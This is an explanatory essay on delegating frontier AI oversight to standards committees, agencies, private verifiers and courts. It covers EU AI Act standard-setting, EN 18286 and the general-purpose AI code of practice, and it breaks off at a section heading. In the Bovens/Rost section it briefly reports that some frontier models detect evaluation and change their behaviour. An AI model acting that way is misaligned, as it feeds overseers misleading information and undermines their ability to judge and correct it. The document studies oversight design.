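# Delegating Frontier AI Oversight to Standards Bodies, Licensing Agencies and Courts, and What Happens to Accountability

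## What handing over AI oversight means, and which safeguards are at stake

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American bills usually identify these models as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Many legislators now want some public check on what such models can do and how developers handle the dangers, but few of them write the technical rules or do the checking themselves. They delegate by giving another body powers that the legislature could have kept: to write rules, check compliance, grant permission or decide disputes. That body may be a government agency, a court or a private organisation, such as a committee of engineers that writes technical standards or a firm licensed by the government to examine AI developers.

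Governments have delegated decisions in other fields for more than a century. Over that time, people outside the deciding bodies gained safeguards, meaning ways to influence, see, contest or correct a decision. In the United States, most of these safeguards developed around public agencies, and they do not automatically apply when the work goes to another kind of body.

### Five tasks, possibly five bodies

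Suppose a company has trained a frontier model that might help a person with no training in biology to make a dangerous virus. Overseeing that model involves five tasks:

1. Setting the acceptable risk: how much extra danger should the public bear in return for what the model is good for?
2. Writing the technical rules, which here means a test: the questions to put to the model, and the score at which it fails.
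3. Checking, either by running the test or by inspecting the company's own results.
4. Granting permission to release the model, and withdrawing it if the danger turns out to be worse than expected.
5. Remedying harm, if somebody does use the model to start an outbreak.

Congress could set a safety requirement in a statute and leave a standards committee to design the test. A licensed private laboratory could run the test, a federal agency could read the laboratory's report and permit the release, and a court could award damages afterwards. Existing arrangements already divide the work. In Britain, a government institute evaluates frontier models before release, but the company decides whether to release them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares this arrangement with five others.

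How much power a private body gains over policy depends on which task it is given. A private laboratory that runs a public agency's test has little room to make policy, but a private committee that sets the failing score in effect decides how much danger is tolerable, regardless of the statute's general language about safety.

### What it takes to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He defined it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

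Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential to accountability, even if nobody ends up facing any. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose bad management and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Under this definition, a company that posts a long safety report online is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body can question it about the report and act on the answers. Bovens values openness because a forum needs information to judge conduct, but he counts it only as a precondition for accountability. A committee that consults the public before writing a standard offers participation rather than accountability, which comes after the decision. A minister who gives orders exercises control, which is also distinct from accountability.

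Delegation adds a second accountability relationship: the developer answers to the overseer, and the overseer must answer to someone else. Bovens describes a chain of delegation in parliamentary systems from voters to representatives, ministers and civil servants, with accountability running in the opposite direction. A private verifier has no obvious place in that chain. If only the company it examines can question it or end its contract, the verifier is accountable to the wrong forum.

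Splitting the five tasks also creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If the virus test misses a dangerous ability, the legislators can blame the committee for the test, the laboratory can say it ran the test correctly, and the agency can say it relied on a valid report, and all three may be right.

Rost applied Bovens's conditions to AI. For COMPAS, a program some American courts use in sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, Rost rated accountability as "strained" because the vendor's trade secrets block information and the vendor faces no regular forum in which it must justify errors. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI got the top rating, because reviewers see evidence before sale and the agency can order recalls. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings. Rost also raises a problem specific to frontier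 models. Some detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even a forum with full legal access could receive misleading information, whoever the overseer is.

### The baseline: a statute that a US agency carries out

In the most familiar American design, which is a useful point of comparison, Congress passes a statute and a federal agency fills in the details, mostly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes how courts enforce that Act.

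The first safeguard is legislative control. An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, it must point to clear authorisation from Congress before it regulates on matters of great economic and political significance, so an agency that wanted to license frontier models under an older, vaguely worded statute would have a weak legal case. After delegating power, Congress can still hold oversight hearings, repeal regulations and amend the agency's authority (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

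The next safeguard is notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send comments, and the agency must answer the significant ones before it issues the final rule. Courts enforce this duty. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to respond adequately to one concern raised in the comments. An agency can skip these steps for "good cause", meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025). It may then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but can still be reviewed by courts (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). An agency that learned of a dangerous model a few weeks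 before release might well try this route.

The agency must also examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A court will judge the decision only on the reasons the agency gave, and will not supply better ones.

Agencies make most rules through a written process and rarely hold formal, trial-like hearings. Hearings matter more when an agency decides an individual case, such as whether to withdraw a company's licence, where the company is entitled to a fair procedure.

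A separate statute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. Its exemptions include trade secrets and confidential business information, which could cover much of what an AI developer hands over.

The final safeguard is judicial review, a court's power to set aside a decision that is unlawful, unreasoned or unfairly made. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading. They sometimes still defer more to an agency's scientific predictions.

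The 1946 Act imposes all of these duties on an "agency", which it defines as an authority of the United States government. The definition excludes Congress and the courts, and the Supreme Court has held that it also excludes the president. It would not ordinarily cover a private standards committee or testing firm. Courts place some limits on how much public power a legislature may give to private bodies, but such a body will usually have to give notice and reasons and submit to review only if the legislature writes those requirements into the law.

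### Eight questions for any design

Bovens's definition and the agency baseline provide eight questions to ask about any law or bill, whichever body it puts in charge.

1. Who chose the decision-makers? At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, the president appoints the five commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so voters have an indirect say.
2. Who may take part? Anyone may comment on an agency's proposed rule, although a good comment on a virus test takes expertise and staff time that large companies can afford more easily than anyone else.
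3. Are the rules free to read? Federal agencies publish theirs in an official journal that costs nothing to consult. Private standards bodies often sell their documents.
4. Must the decision-maker give reasons? An agency must.
5. Who pays the checker? Taxpayers or statutory fees pay a government inspector. A private verifier usually sends its bill to the company it examines, and that company may be able to choose another verifier next year.
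6. Can an affected outsider contest the decision? Here the baseline is weaker than it looks. To sue, a person needs "standing", a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can put right. A developer that loses its licence has one. A citizen who merely fears what a licensed model will do may not, and courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against somebody.
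7. Does anyone publish the findings? For an agency the answer depends partly on the statute and partly on FOIA and its exemptions.
8. Who can remove the overseer?

Congress can no longer count on fixed terms to keep a new AI regulator at a distance from the president. The law that created the FTC let the president dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had acted lawfully and that the limits themselves were unconstitutional. As the National Law Review reports in *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court left room for such limits only at an agency that exercises no executive power. An AI regulator that issued licences or brought enforcement cases would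 almost certainly exercise some. Some will see the president's greater control as a gain for democracy, since voters can hold a president responsible for the agency. It also makes it easier for a developer with influence at the White House to influence the regulator.

### Why delegate at all

The usual argument for delegation is that legislators lack the knowledge and the time. According to the 2021 brief for Congress, delegating lets them attend to the "big picture" and leave the technical details to others. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that regulators lack the specialised knowledge too, so it proposes that governments make companies buy oversight from private regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, a frontier developer, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would cover, though the shortage of expertise is real.

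*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, is the fullest early comparison of what different institutions do well. Scherer thinks legislatures have the best claim to decide questions of value, because voters choose their members. He also points out that voters rarely know the details of a bill, and that members of Congress spend hours a day raising money and learn about new technology from lobbyists or from hearings that only a few members attend. Legislatures' great advantage is that they can delegate power, then take it back or cut off funding if they dislike the result.

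Agencies can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone gets hurt. Scherer doubts that these strengths apply fully to AI, because the people who understand a new technology's risks may be the ones building it, and private firms will outbid the government for them. Legislators can design an agency however they like at the start, but much of that flexibility disappears once the statute fixes its structure and procedures.

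Courts are good at finding out what happened in a single case. Lawyers can force a company to hand over internal documents, and judges have long experience dividing blame among several manufacturers. But a court has to wait until harm has occurred and somebody sues. It learns a lot about the product that failed but little about the good that similar products did. Lawyers pick cases for the likely payout, both sides hire experts who will support them, and years can pass before courts in different places settle on a common rule.

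Scherer therefore divides the work. Legislators would state the goals, an expert agency would certify AI systems as safe, and courts would handle compensation. Certification would be voluntary. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be liable without proof of fault. The agency could not ban anything, so his scheme largely does without the fourth task.

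Parts of Scherer's comparison have held up well after ten years. He expected large, visible companies to lead AI development, and they do. His worry about where the experts work applies more strongly to frontier models than to the systems of 2016. But *Slaughter* has weakened one advantage he saw in agencies, that their leaders could be shielded from dismissal. He also notes that legislatures can delegate to private institutions, but he compares only legislatures, agencies and courts, leaving out the standards committees and licensed verifiers that many recent laws rely on.

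The argument from speed is less straightforward than the one from expertise. An agency can revise a rule without waiting for Congress to pass a new statute, but Scherer notes that it must first prepare a regulatory analysis, get approval from a White House office and invite extensive public comment. By then the product may be obsolete. A private body can move faster largely because it can skip these steps, so some of the time it saves would have gone to public comment.

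Legislators and judges have to supervise experts who know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses administrative law to address this problem, although his subject is governance by AI systems. A judge who cannot tell whether a technical decision is correct can still check whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence. If Caputo is right, the case for procedural safeguards gets stronger as the subject gets more technical.

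### Value judgements inside technical rules

Mehmet Bilal Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) disputes an assumption behind the argument from expertise, that legislators can settle questions of value and leave only technical questions to experts. He argues that under the European Union's AI Act, expert bodies largely decide how much risk is acceptable and how to trade one kind of fairness against another, with little participation by the people affected. The resulting rules may work well, which political theorists call output legitimacy, but they lack input legitimacy, which comes from participation and representation. Unver argues from democratic theory and the Act's design and does not trace particular committee decisions, so his article better supports the claim that committees make value choices than the claim that they make them badly.

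Scherer, who favours expert agencies, accepts much of this. He quotes the legal scholar James Freedman, who argued that taking an issue "out of politics" changes the forum that decides it but not the nature of the issue.

The virus test shows how this happens. A low failing score will block models that would have helped medical researchers, while a high one will let through some that could help a poisoner. Biologists can estimate how often each mistake will occur, but their training gives them no special authority to decide which is worse. Scherer wants elected legislators to make that choice, which they can only do by writing something definite into the statute. If they write only "reasonable" or "acceptable", whoever sets the failing score will make the choice instead.

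## Europe's technical standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. Most of the technical detail comes from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. Both are private organisations in Brussels whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN.

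European product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards bodies for specifications that would satisfy them, called harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume they meet the legal requirements it covers unless somebody shows otherwise. The Commission estimates that the standards bodies have produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over thirty years, according to johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political*.

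### EN 18286, from request to legal effect

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete this route. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring it, and EN 18286 sets out what those procedures should contain.

The Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The Act requires the Commission to consult member states' representatives and a balanced advisory forum before making such a request. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that this duty did not yet exist in 2023, so the Commission could skip the consultation. It issued an amended request in 2025.

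JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021, was responsible for drafting the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. One of its working groups, chaired by an organisation that represents small businesses, wrote EN 18286. Commission officials attended as observers. They could explain the law and comment on drafts, but they had no vote and did no drafting.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would have been quicker. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had ruled this out, partly because "risk" has different meanings in the standard and the Act. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while in the Act it means the probability and severity of harm. The British standards body BSI (2026) notes that EN 18286 follows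 the structure of Article 17 instead of the usual template for management standards.

The draft went out to "enquiry", the public comment stage, on October 30, 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. Anyone may submit comments, which national bodies collect. A later iTeh Standards entry, *Artificial intelligence*, shows the national bodies' formal approval vote closing on June 11, 2026. CEN and CENELEC had published the finished text by the end of July.

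The Commission then had to decide whether the standard reflected the law, and found that it did. The standard took legal effect on October 14, 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records. Providers that implement it are now presumed to comply with Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a December briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

The process took almost three and a half years from request to legal effect. The presumption matters more because the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. A provider can conclude that its own procedures satisfy EN 18286 and put the product on sale. A regulator that later disagrees must first overcome the presumption. Only some products, including many medical devices, need an outside certifier's approval before they can be sold.

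### What the standards cover, and what they leave out

These standards are mainly for high-risk systems, a category the Act defines by use. The category includes AI used in education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border management, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The Commission's request covers only the requirements for high-risk systems. Developers do not have to consult EN 18286 before releasing a frontier model as such.

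The Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. Article 40 would give providers that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity with those duties too. Until such a standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed.

The standards still affect frontier models indirectly. If a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of one, the tool is a high-risk system, and its provider must meet the requirements for such systems, including accuracy and human oversight. But the virus test from the previous section concerns the model itself, and JTC 21 has not been asked to write it.

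### The missed deadline

The standards were due in August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk rules would apply, and CEN and CENELEC missed the date. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what they called an exceptional package to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes its contents:

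- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- If the enquiry on a draft came out positive, the bodies could publish it without the formal vote.
- Where they skipped the vote, they would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The third measure removes much of the reason for holding an enquiry, although, as CEN and CENELEC stress, the enquiry remains open to everybody. Unlike an American agency, the standards bodies could publish a standard before responding to comments on it. A consumer group could therefore find a serious flaw during the enquiry and still see the flawed text published. If the Commission then cited that text, companies that followed it would be presumed to comply with the Act until a corrected edition arrived.

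Several of the committee's own members warned that the package could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reported. The shortcut seems not to have been used for EN 18286 itself, since national bodies held a formal vote on it.

EU legislators also postponed the law's rules for high-risk AI through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules will now apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing from December 2, 2027, and to AI safety components in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give the late standards as one reason, along with member states' delays in setting up their own authorities.

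JTC 21's lateness contributed to a postponement of the AI Act, though nobody had given it the power to postpone the law and there is no sign that it wanted to. When legislators pass a law that is workable only with a document from another body, they give that body some control over when the law begins.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that while there is no standard, providers write the detail themselves, which matters to anyone who objects to a private committee writing it. A company that has to certify its system as sufficiently accurate, with no published figure to meet, must choose its own, and its paperwork may be the only measure available when a case reaches court. The article's example is the Dutch tax authority's fraud-scoring algorithm, which led to false accusations against about 26,000 families. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate,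 so there was no outside benchmark to force an earlier correction. The Omnibus makes this argument somewhat less urgent, because providers of high-risk systems now have no such certification duty until the end of 2027, but it will apply in full again if more standards are not in place by then.

As of early December 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard that lawyers and officials reported as cited. JTC 21's standards on risk management and conformity assessment, both central to the request, were still to come.

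### Who sits on the committee

Figures on JTC 21's membership are poor. The Commission says it holds no official statistics. The committee's online member list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

The only available count of JTC 21's experts by affiliation comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, more than half of the experts in that count were from civil-society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were "independents". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate the work.

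Both could be right. The questionnaire relied on experts to describe themselves, and the Commission does not say how many replied. The word "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory has asked for a rule that would make consultants name their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who does the work, since it counts an academic who joins a call once a month the same as an engineer whose employer pays her to spend half her week on standards. The legal scholar Gerdemann, whom Berendt and colleagues cite, finds that well-resourced international companies do most of the work, as they do in ordinary product safety.

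The Commission argues that industry should have a prominent role because the work needs technical knowledge and companies will be the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to include engineers, but weaker reasons to let them outnumber other participants or stay in the process longer than them on questions such as how many qualified applicants a recruitment tool may wrongly reject.

The EU's standardisation regulation gives a recognised role to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, and the EU pays for part of their participation. Their EU grants average about €4.2 million a year in total, including €1.37 million for the consumer body, ANEC, and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. The money covers standardisation on all subjects, not only AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and, according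 to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group, while the environmental body mostly monitors the work. The Commission acknowledges that all four struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and how the standards bodies govern themselves.

Participation in European standard-setting is better than critics sometimes imply, though it depends on grants and participants' stamina. Under the Act, participants need only "seek" balanced representation.

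### May the EU delegate this much?

Berendt and colleagues object that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. Either may lodge a formal objection, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Parliament can, however, block the Commission's additions to the Act's list of high-risk uses. It therefore has more control over whether the Act covers recruitment software than over what such software must do to comply.

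A second objection rests on the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court annulled it. Under the doctrine, a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can supervise, but not discretion so wide that the recipient makes policy. The recipient must also meet the duties that would have bound the institution itself, such as giving reasons. In 2014 the Court relaxed the doctrine somewhat for an EU agency that legislation had created and that courts could review. That ruling offers less support for delegating to CEN and CENELEC, because they are private associations.

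Harmonised standards can break the Meroni rule only if they delegate public power. The traditional defence is that they don't, because standards are voluntary, a provider may prove compliance in some other way, and only the Commission's decision to cite a standard has legal force. But the legal scholar Martin Ebers, as Berendt and colleagues report, observes that the cost and paperwork of an alternative usually lead companies to use the standard anyway.

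The Court of Justice made the traditional defence harder to maintain in *James Elliott* (2016). An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone that contained pyrite. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder sued the supplier. The contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had jurisdiction to interpret a standard written by a private body. The Court held that it did. A harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, because the Commission requests it, monitors the drafting and decides whether to publish the reference. The Court also held that the European standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding the contract claim, so following a standard will not necessarily protect a company from a lawsuit.

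*James Elliott* supports both sides of the argument over Meroni. If a private committee's text is part of EU law, calling it voluntary is a weak defence. But the Court relied on the Commission's control to reach that result, and a body under close control is easier to defend under the Meroni doctrine. The Court did not decide whether the control is close enough to satisfy Meroni, or whether a person could ask it to strike down the content of a standard. Ebers counts the lack of such review among his objections. A private person could try to challenge the Commission's decision to cite a standard, but EU courts hear such direct challenges only in narrow circumstances.

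### A law with a price tag

DIN's catalogue lists the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, the same starting price as the draft during its public enquiry (DIN (2026)). A large developer can easily afford this, but it is strange that a job applicant should have to pay that much to read part of the law and find out what the maker of a screening tool had to do.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. On appeal, the Court of Justice found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024), because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. The Court did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted at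 all.

The ruling is narrower than commonly believed, because it concerned what the Commission must disclose on request. It did not order standards bodies to put their catalogues online for free. The Commission says it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, which since October 2026 should include EN 18286. Readers who know the EU's access rules and are willing to wait can therefore request the standard instead of buying it.

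The Commission reads the judgment as covering only standards it has already cited, not drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because an uncited draft has no legal effect. It adds that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, people gain a right to see the text only when it is too late to change it. They can read a draft during the enquiry, but they cannot see who wrote it or what the committee discussed.

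In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was writing EN 18286. The Commission replied that it held no such documents. Several of its officials can log in to JTC 21's online folders, but the Commission says the platform does not record employers and that CEN and CENELEC hold the agendas and minutes. The campaigners had a right to request a review of the reply but did not use it. They took the wider issue to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions.

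CEN and CENELEC's rules reinforce the secrecy. Working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies, and under a code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said what outside the official minutes without consent. Some confidentiality helps experts speak frankly and change their minds, but it also leaves outsiders with no public record of why the committee rejected a comment. Until the first drafts went out for comment, anyone who wanted a clear picture of the planned standards needed insider access or fragments of minutes, according to a contributor to the AI Standards Hub.

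In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took the view that the Court had not ruled either way on minutes and participant lists. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies. In November she asked the Commission to make AI standard-setting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot compel the Commission to do so and, like the ombudsman in Bovens's example, depends on others to impose any consequences. She also has authority only over the Commission, so CEN and CENELEC answer to her indirectly.

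The EU's standardisation regulation dates from 2012. The Commission published an evaluation of it in June 2025, and consumer organisations have been calling for a replacement with stronger rules on transparency and representation.

### How much control the Commission has

Defenders of the system rely heavily on the Commission, which can refuse to cite a standard. Its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it is willing to turn down a respected text. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission uses its own staff to review the AI standards, whereas in other fields it has often relied on outside consultants.

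This control has limits, some of which the Commission itself insists on. It says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content so long as the procedure was lawful and the text fits the legislation. It uses a checklist to assess whether requirements are clear, whether tests are reproducible and whether the standard contradicts the law. But where the Act requires only that accuracy be "appropriate", almost any figure the committee chose would fit the legislation, and the checklist would not show whether it was the right one. The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, which fits awkwardly with EN 18286, a standard about how companies organise themselves.

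If the standards bodies fail to deliver, or deliver inadequate standards, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. The rules would then come from a public institution that Parliament can question and courts can review. In February 2026, about six months after the missed deadline, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It was considering guidance instead, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient.

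The Commission may have good reasons for not taking over the drafting. Reviewing a draft takes much less expertise than writing one, and the Commission wants industry to accept the result. But the standards bodies now know they can be more than a year late without the Commission using its power to take over, so I expect that threat to put less pressure on them to meet the next deadline.

### Settled questions and fast-moving ones

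In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi propose a smaller role for established standards bodies. They conclude that these bodies should handle well-understood "trailing-edge" problems and form partnerships with newer institutions, which would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. The newer institutions they discuss include government AI security institutes, the engineering consortium MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about international standards for fairness in large language models. The interviewees valued the established bodies' reputation and careful procedures, but saw problems with participation, questions of value and the pace of the technology. The study mainly covered ISO and similar global bodies, though many European standards derive from ISO's work.

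EN 18286 supports the first half of the proposal. A company's procedures for testing and record-keeping do not go out of date with every new model, so a standard for them can be developed slowly and still be useful, and the slow process gave consumer and small-business representatives time to contribute. The virus test supports the second half. If JTC 21 had started developing such a test in May 2023 and taken as long as it did with EN 18286, developers would have released several generations of models before the test had any legal effect.

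The proposal is weaker on accountability. The newer institutions are fast partly because they don't have to hold an enquiry or wait for national votes. A security institute at least answers to a government. If the Frontier Model Forum set the failing score for a virus test, developers would be setting the threshold for their own models, with fewer outsiders present than in JTC 21. A partnership with a standards body would not fix this unless the partner had to publish its drafts, respond to comments and name its authors.

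Sorting questions by speed also leaves some of the hardest ones with the technical committees. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness because it is a relatively mature subject, yet they call the meaning of "fair" highly contentious. Researchers have studied biased hiring software for years and can measure the bias in many ways, but technical research cannot determine how much bias a rejected applicant should have to accept.

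Public bodies have written this kind of rule before. In 1978 American federal agencies issued guidelines on employment tests that covered how to compare pass rates between groups and what gap should count as a problem. Just Security's article praises the guidelines for combining legal and technical knowledge, and notes that almost fifty years later neither the agencies nor Congress has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

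## Europe's code of practice for the largest models

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. In a few short paragraphs, Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

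Until a harmonised standard sets out the details, providers can rely on the code of practice that the Commission published under Article 56 on July 10, 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Providers that sign it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty.

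Signatories do not get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had broken the law despite keeping every commitment in the code.

### Who wrote it

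About nine months before publication, the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three working groups wrote the safety and security chapter. Their chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One of the six vice-chairs was Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the study of standards bodies discussed in the previous section. All nine names are on the cover, so readers can see who was responsible for the text, which they can't easily find out for EN 18286. But the Commission chose all nine without needing Parliament to confirm them.

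The drafting process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Three public drafts came before the final version. Most participants sent written comments and attended large online meetings, while model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs needed to know whether companies could do what the drafts required, but the workshops let the companies argue their case without a consumer group or an outside scientist there to respond.

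The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, dropped the key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of how well a signatory is doing. It stated that they were not expected to return and pointed to sharper reporting commitments instead. The draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version of the chapter has ten. The drafters merged and moved some material, so the lower number doesn't prove that the chapter got weaker. Independent external assessment, for example, lost its own commitment and moved to an appendix, but it is still a duty. The loss of the indicators matters more to outsiders, because judging a signatory now means reading its reports, and most of those go only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

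Signatories still have a say in how the code is interpreted, through a Signatory Taskforce they set up to help apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs it. The European Commission also publishes guidance. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a single commitment, about which managers should be responsible for which risks, and gives companies a detailed checklist.

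### The virus test under the code

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Suppose the company in the first section's virus example has signed the code. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* turns the general duty into these steps:

1. The company must assess whether the model could help with biological attacks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons make up one of four risks that every signatory has to examine. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
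2. It develops scenarios for how the harm could happen and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
3. It tests the model, partly with open-ended exercises that may turn up abilities nobody thought to look for.
4. It brings in qualified independent evaluators.
5. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined itself, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the answer is no, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.
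6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report containing the results, the reasons for going ahead, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The fourth step has two exceptions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company may forgo outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts. It must justify this in the Model Report. When it does use outside evaluators, it chooses them and explains the choice. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, a condition that many commercial auditors could not meet.

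More outsiders get access after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, again with an exception for comparably safe models. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot use its disclosure policy to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A biologist can therefore tell the public what the company's virus test missed, but only if the company selected her for access.

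The fifth step returns the hardest decision to the developer. Parliament and the member states left the detail to a code, the Commission appointed experts to write it, and the experts let each company define its own tiers. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be beyond what the model has reached, and the company has to justify them to the AI Office. But the code sets no failing score for the virus test, so two signatories could choose different ones and both comply. The experts had a reasonable excuse, since there is no agreed way to measure this danger and a number fixed in July 2025 might be useless by now.

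Companies can release a model without the AI Office's approval. The office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. A dangerous model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before officials see the complete test results.

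### Signatories and absentees

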